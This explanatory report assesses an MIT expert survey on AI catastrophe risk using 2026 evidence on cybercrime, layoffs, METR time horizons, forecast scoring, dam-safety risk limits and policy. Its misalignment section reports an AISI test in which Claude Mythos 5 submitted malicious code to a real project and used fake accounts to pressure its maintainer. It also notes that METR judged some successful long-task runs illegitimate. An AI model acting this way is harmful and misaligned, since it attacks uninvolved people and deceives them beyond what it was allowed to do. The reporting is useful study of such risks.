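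The choice will matter more as AI spreads. If nearly every criminal eventually uses AI, as nearly every criminal now uses a computer, AI will be "involved" in nearly all cybercrime. At least one panel member counted losses involving AI in full. Those losses would pass $100 billion even if total theft stayed the same.

Counting only the extra losses better measures what AI has done, but it requires estimating what would have happened without AI. That estimate should also include the crimes AI prevents. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that defenders benefit from AI too, and that AI could even reduce the damage overall. They suggest looking for indirect evidence, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. This evidence can show that criminals are using AI, but using it to estimate losses in dollars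 would still take a lot of guesswork.

### Software flaws and cyberattacks in 2026

By mid-November 2026, the number of software flaws newly recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

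A steady share can still mean that more flaws are exploited. If 1.4% of twice as many flaws are exploited, attackers have about 1,400 to use instead of fewer than 700. But software becomes safer when a researcher finds a flaw and a company fixes it, and many of the new ones may have been in old programs for years. These numbers don't measure losses, since one exploited flaw can cost nothing or billions.

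The most alarming case of the autumn involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites were patched. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

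This event could have become a very large disaster, but it didn't within the first week. It is also hard to attribute to AI. Without AI, the researchers might not have found the flaws that month, which would have spared website owners an emergency. But the flaws would still have existed, and someone else could have found them, perhaps a criminal who told nobody.

### Layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If each of those workers had earned $100,000 a year and spent a year out of work, as in one panel member's example, together they would have lost about $21 billion in pay. That amount falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic losses on the scale.

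The count starts more than two years before the survey's period, which began in September 2025, and averages about 59,000 layoffs a year. The recent rate is probably much higher, because companies rarely blamed AI for layoffs in the early years. But even if all 208,000 layoffs had come since September 2025, the rate would be about 178,000 a year, below the 200,000 a year that a catastrophe within five years would require on the same assumptions. That rate is easy to imagine if companies adopt AI quickly, so the panel's 11% estimate for inequality and unemployment, even with pragmatic mitigations, doesn't look excessive when harm is counted this way. It would still be strange to call this a catastrophe, because a large country's labour market can absorb a million layoffs over five years.

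The $21 billion figure could easily be too high or too low. Many of the workers probably earned less than $100,000 or found a new job within months. Executives may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than admitting that sales are weak. But the count leaves out freelancers who lost clients and people companies never hired because AI could do the work. An expert who subtracted benefits from harm would also have to include the 319,000 jobs above trend that Goldman estimates data centre construction has created.

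### A model that attacked a real project

Much less harm has been recorded from misalignment, which the panel gave about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. The best-documented case of 2026 happened in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted.

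The outcome was negligible on the survey's scale, and a database of losses would omit it, but the model's behaviour matters. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't measure how often customers would see such behaviour.

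One panel member argued that some capable models would be misaligned and that their developers would not notice at first. The incident is some evidence for the first claim. It doesn't support the second, since people discovered this attack, though undiscovered attacks would not be in any record.

### Whether AI is improving as fast as the panel expected

The same panel member predicted that by 2030, AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours. This is one of the few claims in the comments that readers can already check against measurements.

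METR gives models a large set of tasks and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, which is closer to what "reliably" means, is always shorter.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, gives METR's results for GPT-5, the leading model just before the survey. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* give those for the following winter. The most recent results are from November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

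| When | Leading public model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | – |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | – |

At 50% success, AI reached the bottom of the panel member's range almost four years early. Faisal reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The long-run doubling time was about 210 days when ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Even people who follow these measurements closely expected slower progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

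The prediction was about reliable success, though, which AI has not yet reached. According to Metavert, the 80% horizon is usually between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be 4 to 10 hours. At the current pace, the 80% horizon would reach 80 hours between late 2027 and early 2028, and even at the old pace it would get there by about spring 2029. The panel member called the forecast conservative, and that description has been right so far.

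These measurements have become less precise as models improve. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks took eight hours or longer. Cotra notes that METR often has to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert also reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

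Equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't explain the recent gains.

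Models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at work a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An attack on a power grid would involve both kinds of work. A program can check whether malicious code runs, but choosing targets and staying hidden for weeks takes judgement.

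AI has become capable faster than at least one worried expert assumed, but recorded harm has stayed far below catastrophic levels. A pessimist can argue that the dangerous capabilities are only now arriving and that most of the five years remain. Capability was never the main obstacle, a sceptic can answer, because an attacker also needs a motive, access and luck, and defenders have the same tools. The next two years, with models that can work alone for weeks, will provide much better evidence about this than the past year did.

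### Why a quiet year proves little

A 20% chance that a risk will cause a catastrophe within five years, spread evenly, is about a 4.4% chance each year. A 10% chance over the same period is about 2.1% each year. A forecaster who gave either estimate would therefore have been at least 95% sure that the first year would pass without a catastrophe.

A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for choosing between the 20% and 1% estimates. A reader who thought the two equally likely in September 2025 would lower the probability of the 20% estimate from 50% to about 49% after one such year, and to about 45% after five. If the danger grows as AI improves, the first year is even weaker evidence, because most of the 20% risk would fall in later years.

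A first year without a catastrophe is a slightly better test of the estimates when many risks are considered together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, spread evenly over five years, the chance of none in the first year would be about 68%. But the risks overlap and share causes, so a year without a catastrophe was more likely than that.

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. If one does happen, they score 0.64 and 0.98. Even if the true chance is 20%, the person who said 1% will get the better score four times out of five. Finding out who is well calibrated takes many forecasts, and 24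 overlapping ones with the same deadline are not nearly enough.

### What a question that could be scored would look like

The survey's estimates also can't be scored as they stand, because two people could look at the same events in 2030 and disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened. A question that could be scored might read: "Between January 2027 and September 2030, will a single cyberattack cause at least $100 billion in direct losses, according to the median estimate of three named insurers, and will an official investigation conclude that the attackers could not have carried it out without AI?"

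This wording specifies whether to add up separate losses, which costs to count, who measures them and how to decide whether AI was the cause. It would also need a deadline for the insurers and investigators to report, since the cost of a large attack may be disputed for years. For unemployment, it would need a comparison, such as the number of jobs economists had forecast for an economy without AI, and a rule for whether new jobs offset lost ones.

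A harder problem is that the headline estimates assume business as usual. If governments add new rules and no catastrophe follows, the panel can fairly say that its condition wasn't met. If the survey had asked experts for a third estimate, of what they thought would actually happen, readers could have checked it against events.

A precise question also leaves out some harms. The example above doesn't count a slow rise in fraud, an attack that AI merely made cheaper, or any harm to democracy or privacy. Researchers could cover more of these harms by asking several questions, and they would get results much sooner with lower thresholds. The panel already put points on the severe level, which starts at 100 deaths or $100 million. Events of that size are common enough that well-defined questions about them could begin to show, within a year or two, whether these experts tend to expect too much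 harm or too little.

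## Whether a 10% risk is tolerable, and what the authors ask for

Saeri and colleagues argue that other dangerous industries would not accept a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years. In their paper's discussion section, they write that this risk would be intolerable under "many" risk-governance frameworks, but in the conclusion they write "most". The wording on MIT's results site is "most established" frameworks, and the site adds that such a risk would trigger mandatory mitigation.

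The paper cites two frameworks, from the US Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE). Both agencies manage dams and drew on the same British approach to industrial safety, so their guidelines can't show what most frameworks would allow. Both contain numerical limits, so readers can check whether a 10% risk would exceed them.

### How the dam guidelines set their limits

The Bureau of Reclamation has used numerical guidelines since 1997. For each dam, engineers estimate the chance that it fails in a given year and the number of people who would die. They multiply the two to get the expected deaths per year. For example, a dam with a 1 in 50,000 annual chance of a failure that kills 40 people has 0.0008 expected deaths per year.

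In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the limit depends on how many people would die.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Limit |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 chance of failure a year |
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.001 expected deaths a year, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure if 100 people would die |
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failure a year |

The first limit protects people living below the dam, however few they are. An average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying from any cause in a given year, which is 90 times the limit, so a dam that meets the limit adds little to the danger people already face.

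The limit tightens above 10 deaths because people object more to one large disaster than to many small accidents. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) gives the example of American roads, where more than 100 people may die in a day without most of the public hearing about any of the crashes. A plane crash that killed as many would be international news.

The limit stops tightening above 1,000 deaths. Making a very safe dam slightly safer can be extremely expensive, and the agency would rather spend the money on dams that are more likely to fail.

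USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) also has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the person most at risk, and a separate limit for disasters with many deaths. Beyond these limits, USACE considers whether the benefits of a dam or levee justify the risk, whether people know about the danger, whether the operator monitors it properly, and whether there is an affordable and acceptable way to reduce the risk.

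### Comparing the survey with the limits

The survey's percentages cover five years and the dam limits cover one, so comparing them requires converting the survey's figures to annual risks. If the chance of a catastrophe, p, is the same every year, the chance of getting through five years without one is (1 − p)⁵. For a 10% five-year risk, (1 − p)⁵ = 0.9, so p is about 2.1%.

A catastrophe that killed one million people would then mean 0.021 × 1,000,000, or about 21,000 expected deaths a year. The bottom row of the table, which applies to a disaster this large, allows a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year, or one expected death a year if a million people would die. A 10% risk over five years is about 21,000 times that limit.

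This conclusion doesn't require the panel's estimates to be accurate. The dam limit allows at most a 0.0005% chance of a million deaths over five years. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Spread over about eight years, that is roughly 12 times the limit. So Saeri and colleagues are right about these two frameworks if the catastrophe is mass death.

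The same risk would pass USACE's test for individuals if everyone in the world were equally exposed. With 21,000 expected deaths a year among about eight billion people, each person's annual chance of dying would be around 1 in 400,000, which is 40 times lower than the limit. The risk is intolerable by the standards for dams because so many people could die at once.

### Where the comparison breaks down

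A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey, so many of the catastrophes might not kill anyone. The Bureau of Reclamation has no numerical limit for accidents that cause damage without deaths. It began to pay more attention to them after 2017, when damage to the spillway of Oroville Dam in California forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate. The dam held, but repairs cost over $1 billion. Engineers now plot such accidents on a chart of likelihood against cost, but only to compare them with each other.

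A 10% chance of a $100 billion loss is also less unusual than it sounds. Judging by the record since 1995, a natural disaster that expensive is more likely than not in any five-year period. Governments try to reduce the damage, but they treat the risk as tolerable.

How much this matters depends on the risk category. Suppose 99% of a 10% estimate came from financial losses and other harm without mass deaths. The remaining 0.1% chance of mass deaths over five years would still be about 200 times the dam limit. That split could easily apply to weapons and cyberattacks. It is much harder to see how inequality and unemployment caused by AI would kill a million people by 2030, so the dam limits may not apply to that estimate.

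The survey's percentages are also opinions, though the Bureau of Reclamation generally relies on expert judgement for its probabilities too. But its engineers first describe each way a dam could fail as a chain of events. One of its examples starts with water seeping through fractured granite and washing away soil under the dam, and ends with the crest giving way. The engineers estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities.

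They can also compare the result with the record of past failures. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, statistics from the 1980s show that American dams failed about 1.4 times per 10,000 years of operation. The MIT panel had no such record for most risks, and its experts divided their 100 points for each category without having to spell out the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

The New South Wales Dam Safety Committee, an Australian regulator, has little confidence in risk estimates below 1 in 100,000 a year, even for dams. It would be difficult to show that an AI risk was below 1 in 1,000,000.

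Another difference is that the guidelines apply to one dam at a time, while each risk category covers AI systems everywhere. If each of the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 dams and dikes had 0.001 expected deaths a year, the total would be 0.36. Comparing that total with a whole category of AI risk is fairer, but it hardly changes the result for mass death.

### What happens when a dam exceeds the limit

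MIT's claim that a 10% risk would trigger mandatory mitigation goes beyond both sets of guidelines. The Bureau of Reclamation says the limits "were never intended to be operated as strict criteria", because risk estimates are approximate. The case for action gets stronger as a dam's risk rises further above the limit, but engineers also have to explain in writing why the agency should act. The agency can leave the risk above the limit if there is a good case for it.

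When engineers have little confidence in an estimate, the Bureau of Reclamation tells them to improve it first and to consider feasible temporary precautions, such as closer monitoring or a lower water level. A government that treated the survey the same way would first ask for better estimates of the worst risks and take some cheap precautions while it waited.

USACE normally considers a risk above its limit for disasters unacceptable, but makes exceptions when the benefits to society are large and further reduction isn't justified or feasible. The survey didn't ask about AI's benefits. If AI helped researchers prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year, far more than the 21,000 expected deaths in the calculation above. A government following USACE's approach would have to consider that benefit, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because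 the people who benefit may not be the ones who die, and some catastrophes would kill far more than a million.

USACE makes these judgements about dams and levees on behalf of the American public. Nobody has that role for AI worldwide. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of an accepted limit lets AI companies use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that outsiders can't verify.

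Borrowing a limit from another industry wouldn't easily solve this. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, industries calculate acceptable risk differently. For a medical device, the US regulator considers how likely it is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients use it. Nobody can provide comparable numbers for a general-purpose AI model that millions of people use for different tasks.

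*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how organizations following standard risk management decide how much risk is acceptable before they measure it, to avoid choosing a limit that suits the result. The MIT team used 10% as a reference level for comparing the categories, then used dam safety to explain what exceeding it meant.

### What the authors ask for

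The authors draw three conclusions from the survey. The first is that risks this large need much stronger mitigation, since five categories of risk stayed above 10% even when experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce them.

The second is that governments should make and enforce rules instead of relying on voluntary action by AI companies. This follows from the authors' argument about moral hazard, which is that a cautious developer pays for safety measures that mostly benefit others. They suggest regulation, legal liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements to make developers bear more of the cost of the harm they cause. Deployers, users and infrastructure providers could add further protection, but the authors warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may take it.

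The third is that some risks need international coordination and structural reform. If one country restricts AI with dangerous capabilities, systems built elsewhere could still harm its people. The authors also think safeguards in AI models can do little about unemployment or the concentration of power, which may call for competition policy and labour protections.

MIT's results site introduces these conclusions with "Experts point to three implications". Many panel members signed the paper and may well agree with it, but the survey had no question about liability, insurance, treaties or competition law. The paper's conclusion also goes beyond the survey when it states that experts judged "sensible regulations" could reduce the worst risks. The experts had only estimated how much harm would remain if organizations and governments made unspecified cost-effective efforts. The conclusion also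 warns that the window for avoiding catastrophe is narrowing, which a survey about one five-year period can't show.

### Whether the survey supports this advice

For readers who accept the estimates as roughly right, the survey supports the general claim that current efforts are inadequate. It is much less useful for choosing what to do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures work, what they cost or what side effects they might have.

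Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, the programme prevents $1 billion in expected losses and is a bad investment. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, it saves 10,000 expected lives at $1 million each, and American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost several times more per life. The survey's estimate would be 10% in both cases, and it doesn't show whether the programme would lower the risk by one percentage point, five or none.

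We can't use the dam limits to decide how much to spend either. Even with pragmatic mitigations, experts gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 2.5% a year. If that meant a million deaths, developers and governments would have to cut the annual chance by a further factor of 25,000 to meet the limit. The mitigations that experts imagined cut the risk by a little under half. Taken literally, the comparison is an argument for stopping the most dangerous development altogether, not for insurance or transparency rules. The authors mention a moratorium only as one possible response to a risk that nobody can reduce.

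Some of the proposed measures could also work against each other. If safety tests are expensive, it may be that only the largest developers can afford them, which would concentrate power further. Breaking up those developers could create more competitors and a faster race. Neither effect is certain, but both deserve attention because the panel rated power centralization and competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks.

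The case for enforceable rules is stronger than this gap in the evidence suggests, because it doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Whether the risk is 1% or 20%, a company has little reason to pay for protecting strangers if its rivals don't. Designing effective rules is harder, since requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities helps only if the tests detect those capabilities and someone can stop the release.

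*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), also led by Saeri, sorts proposed measures into categories but doesn't evaluate how effective they are, what they cost or how they interact. The survey paper suggests a separate Delphi study on effectiveness and feasibility. That would help in choosing which measures to investigate, but experiments and evidence from companies that have tried them would be more convincing than more expert opinion.

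### How policy has moved

Governments have moved in different directions since the experts answered. An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), some duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and the others from 2 August 2028.

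The first date is nearly halfway through the survey's five years, and the second is more than halfway. Any expert who counted these duties as existing practice under business as usual therefore assumed more regulation than Europe will have for much of the period. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps from December 2026, so lawmakers were willing to act quickly against a specific harm while delaying broader rules.

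Britain has prioritised an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

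This is close to what the authors ask for on coordination, and the G20 includes both the US and China. But the Compact is only a proposal, and agreeing on principles is much easier than enforcing them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. If the negotiations take years, Britain could go that long without either the principles or a bill.

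China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

The Trump administration issued an executive order on government access to advanced models before their release, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws unusually quickly. TechTarget describes the order as "requiring voluntary early government access", which is a contradiction unless developers are free to refuse. TechTarget argues that governments respond to security threats much faster than to unfairness, job losses or concentrated power. The survey only partly supports this as a criticism, because the experts ranked both security threats (weapons and cyberattacks) and power centralization near the top.

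Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026, and Time reported the change under the headline "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge". Saeri and colleagues cite this story as a sign that self-regulation may fail. They also cite Coggins and colleagues' 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

A company can abandon a voluntary pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient, which is a good reason not to rely on pledges alone. But governments can also weaken or delay their rules, as the European postponement shows.

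No government or regulator appears to have used the survey in a law or official decision so far. The British and Chinese plans deal with some of the same risks, but there is no evidence that the survey influenced either.
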